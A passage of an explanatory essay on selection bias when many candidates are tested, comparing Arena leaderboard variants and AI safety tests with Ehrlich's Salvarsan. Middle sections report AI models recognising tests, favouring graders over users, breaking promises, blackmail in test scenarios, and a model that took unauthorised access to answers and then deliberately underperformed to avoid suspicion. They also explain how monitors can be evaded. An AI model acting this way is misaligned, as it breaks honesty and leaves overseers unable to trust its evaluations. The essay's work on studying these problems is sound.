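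The paper also criticises the way Arena retired older models. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of its 243 models appeared in almost no comparisons. In a simulation with four models, the researchers changed the mix of tasks halfway through and retired one model at the same point. All four ended up in the wrong order. An AI developer could make the same mistake by comparing a new variant's score with an older variant's score from before the test changed.

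### Arena's reply

Willison quotes Arena's first reply: "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." This rule stops a company from advertising one variant's score while releasing another. It doesn't remove selection bias, because a company can still release whichever variant scored highest and have that score published. Willison similarly complained that the reply skipped over the paper's point.

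A longer reply from LMArena, as the organisation was then called, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues calculate nearly 18 points for identical variants, but their approximation overestimates the bias, and the exact figure under their assumptions is about 14. The two sides are therefore close on this narrow question. A model with an 11-point lead would win only about 51.6% of comparisons, though that lead can raise it a few places on a crowded leaderboard.

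LMArena also objected to the paper's original plot, which it took as claiming a gain of more than 100 points, because the size of the gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the scores varied. This criticism is fair, and the 50-point figure also depends on an assumption about how much the variants differ. LMArena also argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable, since most of the simulated gain would be real.

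LMArena was less convincing about the two identical copies. It correctly noted that their margins of error overlapped, so the scores were consistent with equal quality, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from random error. Picking the highest score also makes its published margin of error unreliable. A 95% margin should contain the true score 95% of the time, but for the best of 27 equal variants it does so only about half the time.

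The two sides also disagreed about access. LMArena replied that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspected that only some providers knew about the option. Both could be right, because an option open to every provider mostly helps those that know about it and have many variants to test.

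### What Arena has changed since

LMArena promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release, if the company behind it had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena introduced a "preliminary" mark on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The mark is broader than the promise, because it covers every model that a company tests anonymously and later releases. It is also vaguer, because it stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes.

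How well this works depends on what Arena does with the old votes. Suppose the best of 27 equal variants has 3,000 votes from private testing and gains 2,000 after release. Combining them reduces the expected overstatement from 13 points to about 8, while using only the new votes removes it. LMArena's reply describes a bias that shrinks as fresh votes accumulate, which suggests that Arena combines the votes. But it can also drop old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

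Other changes make the leaderboard easier to check. According to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena began listing retired models publicly in June 2025 and promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July. That month it also changed how it weighted votes, which widened the margins of error and produced more ties. This should discourage people from reading much into small gaps between scores.

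Arena has not adopted the paper's two main proposals, which were to set a fixed limit on private variants and to publish all their scores. Arena's rules let companies test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints", both in the April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, and in the current one, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Arena gives companies the results privately. They can withdraw an unreleased variant during testing, but they can't stop Arena from testing a model that is already public.

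Private comparison is also becoming a larger business. Arena's *FAQ* explains that AI companies test many variations to find the best one, and that Arena funds itself by selling evaluations to companies, including model developers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these sales were running at $100 million a year by June 2026. The public leaderboard still doesn't show how many variants a winner beat.

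### Safety tests with many candidates

Testing many candidates also causes problems when the test gives a pass or a fail instead of a ranking, as many safety tests do. Suppose a developer has 100 candidates and 20 of them have a dangerous fault. The test catches 90% of the faulty ones and passes 95% of the sound ones. On average, 2 faulty and 76 sound candidates pass, so about 1 in 39 of those that pass is faulty.

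The same test performs much worse on a worse batch:

| Faulty candidates out of 100 | Faulty ones that pass | Sound ones that pass | Share of passes that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 76 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 5 | 47.5 | 9.5% |
| 80 | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

A pass therefore means little unless we know roughly how common the fault is. Variants of one AI model often share a fault because they come from the same checkpoint or training data. The whole batch may then be faulty, and making more variants only raises the chance that a faulty one passes.

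Suppose all 27 of a developer's candidates share a fault, and the test has a 0.9 probability of catching it in each one. If the test's errors are independent, it has a 0.9²⁷, or about 6%, chance of catching all 27, so the chance that at least one faulty candidate passes is about 94%. If the errors are completely shared, the test catches either every candidate or none, and the chance of a false pass is only 10%.

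Independent errors can arise because a model's answers vary from run to run. Shared errors come from a gap in the test, as when OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Most real tests probably have some of each. Independent errors are more likely to let a faulty candidate through, but they also give more warning. On average, about 24 of the 27 candidates will fail, and a developer who looks at the failures should suspect that the ones that passed have the same fault. When the errors are shared and the test misses the fault, all 27 pass and the developer gets no warning.

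Even a perfect score is weak evidence if the developer chose the candidate because of that score. Suppose each of 27 variants misbehaves on 1% of prompts, and testers give each one 300 independent prompts. A single variant has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 27 shows none is 74%. If the developer releases that variant and reports 0 failures in 300 trials, the report is accurate, but readers will probably conclude that the variant is safer than it is.

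### Was 606 just a lucky winner?

The same problem could have misled Ehrlich's laboratory, because it tested hundreds of compounds and testing each one on many animals would have been slow and expensive. Suppose the laboratory had given each of 600 useless compounds to three infected animals, and each animal had a 10% chance of recovering on its own during the test. Any one compound would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeming to cure all three animals, but there would be a 45% chance that at least one of the 600 would seem to.

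Luck can also distort a dose ratio. Suppose 600 compounds all had a true ratio of 1/7, and measurements were typically off by a factor of two. The best measured ratio would be about 1/60, slightly better than the 1/58 that 606 achieved in fowls. If Hata compared only 20 compounds, the best would be about 1/25. An impressive ratio from one round of tests would therefore be fairly weak evidence that a compound was exceptional.

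The case for 606 was much stronger than that because the drug kept succeeding in new tests, and good luck with one set of animals doesn't carry over to the next. It cured fowls and then rabbits, and in the first few hundred patients it healed sores within days. The laboratory had not used the patients' results to pick 606 from the other compounds, so selection bias can't explain those results.

Arsenophenylglycine also kept succeeding in new animal tests, so its good results there were not luck. Its danger to a few patients appeared only when it was tested on people.

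### Testing the finalists again

The simplest remedy is to use the first round of tests to choose finalists, then judge them only on new tests. The second round needs few tests because the first round eliminates most candidates. In the example of the 600 useless compounds, the first round would use 1,800 animals. Testing a compound that won by luck on three more animals would show that it was useless 999 times out of 1,000.

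An AI developer could give each of 27 variants 1,000 votes on a site like Arena, then collect 5,000 fresh votes for each of the top three. That would take 42,000 votes, compared with 135,000 to give all 27 variants 5,000 each. Choosing the best of the three would bring back a little selection bias, but even if all the variants were equal, the bias would be only about 4 points, compared with 22 after the first round.

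The new tests need new prompts as well as new voters. Singh and colleagues found that only 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, but a developer with its own fixed list of questions could easily reuse every question.

If a safety test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 27 faulty candidates passes falls from 94% after one round to 24% after two. If both rounds tend to miss the same faults, the developer needs testers who use a different method.

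### Recording every candidate

A developer that keeps every score can estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck. Suppose 27 variants have 3,000 votes each and their scores have a standard deviation of 9 points. The variance is 81, and voting error accounts for about 40 of it, so roughly half the winner's lead is luck. Outsiders who see only the winner's score cannot make this estimate.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish the scores of all private variants permanently. Companies may not want to reveal unfinished models, but Arena could publish the scores without names. Its older policy allowed it to release data on unlisted models under the label "anonymous". Readers would also need to know which anonymous models came from the same company, because testing ten variants from one company produces a different bias than testing one variant from each of ten companies.

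The record should include failures in safety tests. Knowing that a variant passed after 26 similar ones failed should lead to a very different decision than knowing only that it passed, even though its own result is the same. System cards that cover only the released models leave out these failures.

### Setting limits in advance

Singh and colleagues suggest that each company should test no more than three variants at once. This alone would not limit selection much, since a company could test 27 variants in nine rounds. They also propose a cap for each model launch, which would work better. With three equally good variants and 3,000 votes each, the expected overstatement is about 5 points, compared with 13 for 27 variants.

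A developer that needs many candidates can decide in advance to test each one more thoroughly. Suppose every candidate fails an average of once in 1,000 trials, and the developer wants to keep the chance of wrongly passing any of them below 5%. It would then require about 3,000 failure-free trials for a single candidate, about 6,300 each for 27 candidates, and about 9,400 each for 600. A much larger batch therefore requires only two or three times as many trials per candidate, although the total number of trials rises faster because there are more candidates.

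These calculations work only if the developer fixes the number of candidates and the pass mark before seeing results. A team that keeps making variants until one passes has no fixed number of candidates to correct for. If each faulty variant has a 10% chance of passing, a false pass is more likely than not by the seventh attempt.

### Finding the cause of a failure

When a candidate fails, the developer should find out why before making another. Anthropic did this with the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, when it traced much of the problem to missing training examples and restored them. If it had changed the training at random and kept whichever version passed, it might have ended up with a better score but the same fault.

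The developer can also test a proposed cause. If missing examples caused the fault, restoring them should make several new variants safer, and leaving them out again should bring the fault back. Seeing this pattern across several variants is stronger evidence than a single pass because it is less likely to be luck. If the developer can't find a cause, it should be more suspicious of the next variant that passes and test it much harder than one from a batch with no failures.

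## Candidates that respond to the test

Fresh trials can remove the effect of luck from a score, but not the effect of a candidate's adaptation to the test. Premise 3 of the argument from Ehrlich's precedent is that candidates do not behave differently because someone is testing them, and that nobody has built them to pass the test. An AI model may meet neither condition, whereas every arsenic compound automatically met the first.

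Discussions of this problem often run together three things that need different remedies:

| What happens | Where the adaptation lies | Would a new test of the same kind expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model detects a test and behaves differently during it | In how the model responds to each situation | Only if the model fails to recognise the new test |
| The developer trains the model on material like the test | In the model's weights | Only if the new test differs enough from the training material |
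| The developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes | In the developer's choices | Usually, if the developer has not seen the new test |

A model can recognise a test, benefit from practice on similar cases, or be fitted to the test by its developer, and each can happen without the others. A model that has practised on many similar cases may do well in a test without recognising it as one. A developer who never trains a model on test questions can still fit it to the test by keeping every change that raises the score.

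### Models that notice the test

In March 2025 Apollo Research, the organisation that tested the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when it was in an alignment test. Later research has concentrated on graders, the automated processes that score a model's answers in training or in a test. Training by rewards always involves a grader, so a model that reasons about its grader during training isn't making a mistake. The worry is that the same habit will help it recognise a safety test.

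*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and chose their final action to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted to satisfy the grader without writing about it. In one example, which the researchers picked because it was striking, the model ignored the user's request for an odd number when data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones.

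Since written reasoning misses some cases, developers also examine a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues summarise findings from Anthropic's system cards. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal pattern that represented the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which is good evidence that the model had been using that information and not just storing it.

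A model can also lower its score on purpose. According to the same summary, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A tester who saw only the score would have underestimated what the model could do.

Test awareness can reverse the ranking of two variants. Suppose variant A misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, variant B does so in 10%, and neither misbehaves when it recognises a test. If A recognises half of the test prompts and B recognises 80%, A will misbehave on 2.5% of the prompts and B on 2%. B will look slightly safer even though it misbehaves twice as often in use. If later training raises B's recognition to 90%, its measured rate will halve to 1%, but its behaviour outside the test will not have improved.

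Recognizing a test can make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI describes how a model could correctly identify an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. By the end of the ability-focused training, the reasoning in some scenarios had become so elaborate that OpenAI's researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment test. A correction based on the share of transcripts in which the model mentions a test would therefore be very rough.

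### Whose preferences the model follows

A model whose goal is to behave as its developer intends and a model whose only goal is a good grade will act the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Researchers can tell them apart only by making the two goals conflict.

Stating the conflict in the prompt does not work well. When researchers contrasted the grader's preferred coding style with the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's prior beliefs by training two copies of the same checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

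Describing both sides was necessary because models tend to assume that different authorities agree. In a preliminary experiment, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

Both copies then received a coding assignment in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. They could complete the assignment only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often they broke it, based on about 300 runs per figure.

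| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise (broken promises per promise kept) were about twice as high under the first set of documents for the early checkpoint, and nearly 70 times as high for the late one. The late checkpoint's 87% rate was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so it apparently already acted as if finishing was what counted.

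The 9% is the more troubling figure for anyone running an honesty test. The late checkpoint could look fairly honest if it recognised the test and expected a grader to reward honesty, but it might still break its promise nearly nine times in ten when it took the task for an ordinary coding exercise. The same widening gap appeared in a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator.

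The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it preferred a different style from the one that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred, or that an invented EU law required. Choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints just absorb documents better, because better absorption should have widened the gap in every conflict.

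The increase was clear on short programming problems and on the broken-promise task, but the evidence was mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. The four checkpoints came from a single training run without safety training, so the percentages do not estimate how the released o3 behaved. They show that training for ability can make a model focus more on the grader, but not that it always does.

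To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target for all three on short programming problems. On the other three sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version. This is plausible, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, but the method may still miss a mild preference for users.

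A further check used a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the corresponding figures were 15 and 2 points. In both models, the cheating version was more sensitive to the grader, but the increase was much larger in gpt-oss-120b.

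### Why rewards could spread this habit

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common when a model learns from rewards. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many settings, including the pursuit of reward itself.

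Training strengthens whatever tends to accompany a high score, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 while the others earn 0.5. If each round of training changes the share of each kind in proportion to its reward, grader reasoning rises to 29% of attempts after one round, 39% after two and 51% after three. Real training is more complicated, but the direction is the same.

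Variety in training tasks matters because most tricks work in only one setting. If 1,000 tasks all come from one setting, a trick that works there can earn extra reward 1,000 times. With ten tasks from each of 100 settings, the same trick helps only ten times, but working out what the grader rewards may help in all 1,000. A developer who broadens the training to stop a model from learning narrow tricks could therefore encourage this more general one.

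*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explores the same hypothesis in a deliberately simple model. In this model, the rarer grader reasoning is at the start, the more variety it takes for it to dominate by the end, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting rate. The model can clarify the mechanism, but it can't be used to determine the starting rate for a real system.

Some evidence for the underlying arithmetic comes from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. If *z* measures a trait and *w* is the weight that selection gives to each individual, the change in the average trait is

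Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*) / w̄

where a bar means an average. The covariance term captures selection, which raises a trait that goes along with a high weight. The other term captures changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next.

In the experiment, researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems, rewarded only correct answers, and tracked 15 patterns of activity in the model's twelfth layer. They trained only the later layers, so the same text always produced the same activity in the twelfth. The average activity could change only because the model wrote different text, so selection was the sole cause. Over 20 training steps, the equation accurately accounted for how the patterns changed, though the reward did not directly depend on them. The researchers didn't examine whether the model thought about its grader, so the experiment supports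 the mechanism only in general.

### Training on cases like the test

A model can also pass a test because its developer has taught it the answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to reduce misconduct like Claude Opus 4's blackmail of an engineer. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Anthropic published the scenarios after the model had finished its first stage of training, so it could not have read about them during that stage.

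They first tried the obvious remedy, generating thousands of similar scenarios, keeping transcripts in which the AI behaved well, and training the model on them. They then improved the answers so that the AI explained its ethical reasons instead of just ignoring the opportunity to misbehave. The amounts of training text below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
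|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with better-reasoned answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to those in the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. The test had originally exposed a real gap in Anthropic's safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools to use. After training on similar scenarios, Anthropic could no longer use a good score as evidence that the gap had closed. Kutasov and colleagues regard such training as risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

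Anthropic used this material for two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. The comparison with Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, because the two models probably differed in other ways too.

The advice data worked better. In those conversations, a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so the training looked quite different from the test. The advice data matched the best test result with about one twenty-eighth as much text and also did best in a separate assessment of misaligned behaviour. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.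 An improvement on a test is more convincing when the training looks nothing like the test.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI got a similar result when they used rewards to encourage traits like truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations from fields such as health and education. The models' scores improved on more than 80% of over 50 independent benchmarks. Training for good behaviour can therefore carry over to new settings, and developers don't need to give it up to keep their tests valid.

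### Adjusting a model until it passes

The third problem arises even if every test question stays out of the training data. A developer tests a model, reads the failures, changes something and tests again. Suppose a model fails 6% of a large set of prompts, and the developer's corrections fix all of those failures but only a third of similar failures elsewhere. The model will then pass the whole test but still fail on 4% of prompts in use.

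Anthropic's search for better training data also involved such a loop. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and describe this repeated adjustment as one of the most important parts of the work. The three misconduct tests guided the search that produced the advice data, so the 1% score alone might partly reflect tuning to those tests. The improvement is credible because of the separate assessment.

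Developers have started to automate the loop. Anthropic had Claude train models by itself to improve their scores on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy. An automated researcher can try far more changes than a person can, so it should find good methods sooner, but it will also find a benchmark's weaknesses sooner. A developer therefore needs a separate test to tell whether a higher score comes from a better method or from a weakness in the benchmark.

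### Ehrlich also learned from his results

Ehrlich's chemists used what they learned from one compound to design the next, so feedback from test to candidate is not new. If they had ignored their results, they would have done no better than by mixing chemicals at random. On this view, if feedback discredits a safety test for AI, it should discredit compound 606 as well.

This reply is right about feedback in general, and it fits the mixed record of the animal tests. A chemist guided by infected mice will produce compounds that suit infected mice, and arsenophenylglycine cured every animal species Ehrlich tried it on but then killed some patients. Compound 606 escaped the same objection because doctors tried it on people whose results had played no part in its design. AI developers can do something similar by testing a model on cases that had no influence on its training.

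The reply does not address test awareness. A compound could cure a rabbit only by acting on a real infection, even if the rabbit's body differed from a patient's. A model, however, can pass an honesty test either by being honest or by recognising the test, and the transcript may look the same in both cases.

Test results also change AI models faster than they changed Ehrlich's compounds. Bertheim had to think of each new compound and then make it, so only a few findings from the animal tests could inform the next one. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights after every batch of graded answers, without anyone deciding what the model should learn from them. This creates many more chances for the model to satisfy the grader in a way no one intended.

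### Drug resistance

Ehrlich's laboratory did see this kind of adaptation, but in the parasites. *Magic bullets and moving targets* (Gradmann, 2011) traces the idea of inherited drug resistance to a lecture Ehrlich gave in Berlin in March 1907. Infected animals had stopped responding to drugs after long treatment, which the laboratory first noticed with fuchsin, a red dye. Ehrlich expected the same to happen with any chemical that worked against the parasites.

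The comparison with AI training is closer if the model corresponds to the parasite instead of the drug. A weak dose kills the susceptible trypanosomes and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, a developer who trains a model against every lie that testers detect may leave the undetected ones in place. Resistance was also usually specific to one chemical or a group of related ones, much as practice on one kind of test may not carry over to another.

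Resistance could also depend on the host animal. Gradmann reports that in 1908 two researchers at the Pasteur Institute moved resistant trypanosomes from mice to rats, where the resistance could disappear. It returned when they put the parasites back into mice. Someone who tested the parasites only in rats could have concluded that they were not resistant.

Robert Koch rejected the idea of drug-resistant trypanosomes. In August 1906, while Koch was in Africa, a laboratory servant at his Berlin institute caught sleeping sickness, and the servant's parasites became resistant after treatment with atoxyl. Koch replied that he had never seen this in his own patients and that the doctors in Berlin had used the wrong course of treatment. He put the servant back on atoxyl. But in Africa he had usually given large doses over a few days, and many patients left his camp as soon as they felt better,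 so he had little chance of seeing resistance develop. An AI developer that tests only short conversations could similarly miss a problem that takes hours to appear.

The comparison fails here because the parasites adapted in Ehrlich's screening, while the compounds being tested did not. When trypanosomes became resistant to atoxyl, another laboratory could still measure the drug's effect on ordinary parasites. Resistance made the drug less useful but did not make the earlier measurements false. A model that adapts to a test is the product the developer wants to release, so the adaptation makes the measurement of that product unreliable.

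Ehrlich could also see resistance when it happened, because the parasites were still alive in the blood, whereas a model that has learned to recognise a test passes it, which hides the problem. Resistance turned out to matter little for Salvarsan, the drug he eventually sold. Some patients responded poorly to it after earlier arsenic treatment, but according to Gradmann no Salvarsan-resistant strain of the syphilis microbe ever appeared. This is no reassurance about AI, because it depended on the biology of one microbe.

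Ehrlich used his resistant strains as a sieve to show whether a substance was a new type of drug. Højmark and colleagues checked their method in a similar way, using models that researchers had deliberately trained to please a particular authority or to cheat. Before relying on a new safety test, a developer can try it on models with known faults to see whether it finds them. A test that fails this check is of little use, but one that passes may still miss a fault that developed in some other way.

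### Keeping some tests out of development

The most direct way to protect against training towards a test is to keep some tests that the developer never uses to choose training data or make corrections. These should differ from the development tests in kind, not only in wording. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 would have scored very well on new blackmail scenarios, and only situations less similar to those revealed its remaining misconduct.

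Such a test becomes less useful with repeated use. If a developer changes the model after reading the results, the test has become part of development, and the next version needs a new test. Testers can slow this down by reporting only a pass or a fail and withholding the transcripts, but then the developer learns less about what went wrong. Publishing the test can also weaken it, because later models' training data may include descriptions of it.

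Keeping a test secret does not stop a model from recognising it as a test. Broader safety training may not help either. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly guesses what its grader wants will earn a high reward in training, so there is nothing to correct. They cite preliminary evidence that alignment training carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

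### Making tests realistic

If a model can't distinguish a test from ordinary use, it can't behave differently when tested. A developer can check this by mixing 500 test conversations with 500 real ones and having the model sort them. A score near 50% is mildly reassuring, but the model might be sorting badly on purpose or detecting a difference it doesn't report. A more capable successor may also do the same task easily.

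Artificial scenarios can exaggerate misconduct as well as hide it. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way stories about AI often go. A more realistic scenario might therefore raise or lower the rate of misconduct, and a developer can't know which without trying one.

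Giving a model real tools makes a test more realistic, but the model can then do harm during the test. OpenAI's replays of situations from staff use are a reasonable compromise because the model's new actions need not reach the outside world, but they leave out rare and extreme situations that staff have never encountered.

### Examining the inside of a model

Internal monitors can reveal that a model is aware of its grader even when the model does not say so, but the share of episodes they flag can differ from the share in which the model is aware. Suppose a monitor detects 70% of the episodes in which a model is aware and gives a false alarm in 3% of the rest. If it flags 5% of all episodes, the model is aware in only about 3%, and more than half of the flags are false alarms. To make this correction, the developer needs the monitor's error rates, and measuring them requires episodes in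 which the developer already knows whether the model was aware.

Suppressing the pattern, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, gives stronger evidence. A developer can run the same safety test with and without the suppression, and a rise in misconduct under suppression would suggest the model had been behaving well partly because it recognised the test. Suppression may also disturb other abilities, so the developer should compare its effect with that of an equally large change to an unrelated pattern. If misconduct does not rise, the model may be sound, or the suppression may have missed some of the ways the model recognises a test.

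Changing a model's expectations with invented documents avoids having to find the right pattern, but it takes much more work because each comparison requires training two copies. In some tasks the copies rarely recalled what they had learned from the documents, so a small difference in behaviour is hard to interpret in those cases.

All of these methods lose value if developers train against them. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until an internal monitor stops flagging it, the model may have stopped representing its grader, or it may represent the grader in a form the monitor can't detect. Developers therefore have to keep at least some monitors out of training, for the same reason they have to keep the tests out.

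## Whether the released product is the one that was tested

A test result applies only to the thing tested, even if the candidate could neither recognise the test nor prepare for it. Premise 4 of the argument from Ehrlich's precedent is that the released product is the one that was tested. With Salvarsan, the tested and released products could differ considerably. Hoechst struggled to make consistent batches of the powder, and what entered a patient's vein also depended on the ampoule, the water and the doctor.

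### From the factory to the vein

Workers at Hoechst sealed the powder in ampoules under carbon dioxide because oxygen turned it into a more toxic compound. In *The Composition of Ehrlich's Salvarsan; Resolution of a Century-old Debate*, Lloyd, Morgan and colleagues exposed a sample to air and found that the oxidised compound became its main component within a few hours. This compound is probably also what attacks the syphilis microbe, and Salvarsan seems to release it slowly in the body. A leaking ampoule therefore probably gave the patient too much of the active drug at once. Oxidation also made the powder deadlier to trypanosomes, so a laboratory that tested only how well it killed them would have rated the spoiled drug above the fresh one.

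*A Reinvestigation of Salvarsan and Related Arsenic Chemistry* (Lloyd, 2011) describes how delicate it was to prepare Salvarsan for injection. The doctor first checked the ampoule for leaks, dissolved the powder, and added sodium hydroxide, which caused a solid to form. The doctor then had to add just enough sodium hydroxide to make the solid disappear, because any more would make the injection too alkaline. Lloyd thinks that even a harmless substance would have caused some injuries if prepared and injected this way.

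Ehrlich maintained that most of the deaths and side effects came from doctors giving the drug improperly. If he was right, the compound itself was safer than its record suggests, but the record still reflects the risk of the drug as doctors gave it.

### Testing every batch

When Salvarsan went on sale, *Dioxydiamidoarsenobenzol* reassured British readers that the firm selling it had also made all the material for the first trials. The article called this a guarantee of proper preparation, which was too hopeful. Kober, in *A method of preparing pure dihydrochloride of diaminodioxyarsenobenzene*, wrote that batches from a single maker varied in toxicity more than the maker could explain, and that even Ehrlich's own manufacturers could not keep to a uniform standard. Lloyd and colleagues say Kober also reported that makers had to discard up to half of all batches, and they apply that figure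 to Ehrlich's operation in particular.

Ehrlich had expected some variation. By November 1910 Hoechst was making 12,000 to 14,000 ampoules a day, but the James Lind Library reports that he supplied doctors only after quality controls and further tests in his own laboratory. One test measured how far the drug had oxidised. A batch test has a narrower purpose than a screen. It only has to show that a new batch is no more poisonous than those already in use, not that the compound is a good drug.

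With so many bad batches, the test had to be very accurate. Suppose half the batches are too toxic, and the test catches 90% of these and passes 95% of the others. Nearly one in ten of the batches sold will still be too toxic. A second, independent test of the same accuracy would reduce that to about one in 90. Neither test would catch an ampoule that cracked on the way to the doctor, so the doctor had to inspect each one.

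Chemists spent years looking for the source of the toxicity. Kober suspected the methyl alcohol used in manufacture, but chemists at the British firm Burroughs Wellcome found at most 1.4% of it in the drug. Chemists then suspected sulphur compounds left behind by another ingredient. The American chemist Christiansen found only a weak link between sulphur content and toxicity, and never isolated the substance responsible. But he took Salvarsan that was too toxic to use, oxidised it back to its precursor, purified the precursor and made the drug again. The new product was reliably less toxic, which was good evidence that unidentified impurities, not the compound itself, caused the excess toxicity.

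Batch records also helped clear the drug when something else was at fault. Ballenger describes two doctors, Bohac and Sobotka, whose patients had bladder and rectal trouble after injections. Ehrlich blamed impure methyl alcohol that the doctors had used, because 132 other vials from the same lot had caused no such symptoms elsewhere. If the lot had harmed even one patient in 20, the chance of 132 injections without a case would have been about 0.1%. Ehrlich needed a record of the lot to make this argument, which also depends on the other doctors noticing and reporting such symptoms.

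### Fever from the water

Some patients developed fever and violent shivering after an injection. Wechselmann suspected that dead bacteria and fungi in the distilled water were the cause. McDonagh, the London surgeon, avoided the problem by distilling the water again.

The contamination was probably harder to detect than either doctor realised. In *Microorganisms and Their Relation to Fever*, Hort and Penfold reported in 1912 that water could cause a strong fever in animals even when it contained no microbes, living or dead. The contaminant survived heating and passed through ordinary filters, so a doctor could boil and filter the water, confirm that nothing grew in it, and still give the patient a fever. In the rabbit experiments, using freshly distilled water prevented the fever. Hort and Penfold listed "salvarsan fever" among several fevers that researchers had wrongly blamed on the injected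 substance.

Screening arsenic compounds would not have revealed this fault, because it was in the water that doctors added afterwards. An experimenter could find it by injecting animals with the same water without the drug.

### What Salvarsan was made of

Ehrlich drew Salvarsan, like arsenophenylglycine, as two identical units joined by a double bond between their arsenic atoms. Later chemists doubted this because such bonds are normally very unstable, but they could not agree on an alternative. The powder does not form crystals suitable for X-ray analysis, and the older methods of weighing molecules did not work on it because it does not evaporate.

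In 2005 Lloyd and colleagues used electrospray mass spectrometry, which turns a solution into charged droplets and measures the mass of the molecules in them. They found a mixture of rings. Most had three or five arsenic atoms, some had four or six, and a few were larger. The small rings did not appear to be fragments of bigger molecules that had broken up inside the instrument. The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers changed the voltage, acidity and instrument, and deliberately breaking up the larger rings did not produce smaller ones. An original sample from the archive of Ehrlich's institute gave a closely similar pattern.

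Ehrlich could not have found the mistake from his analysis. He measured the proportion of each element in the powder, and those proportions are the same whether the molecule has two units, a ring of three or a ring of five.

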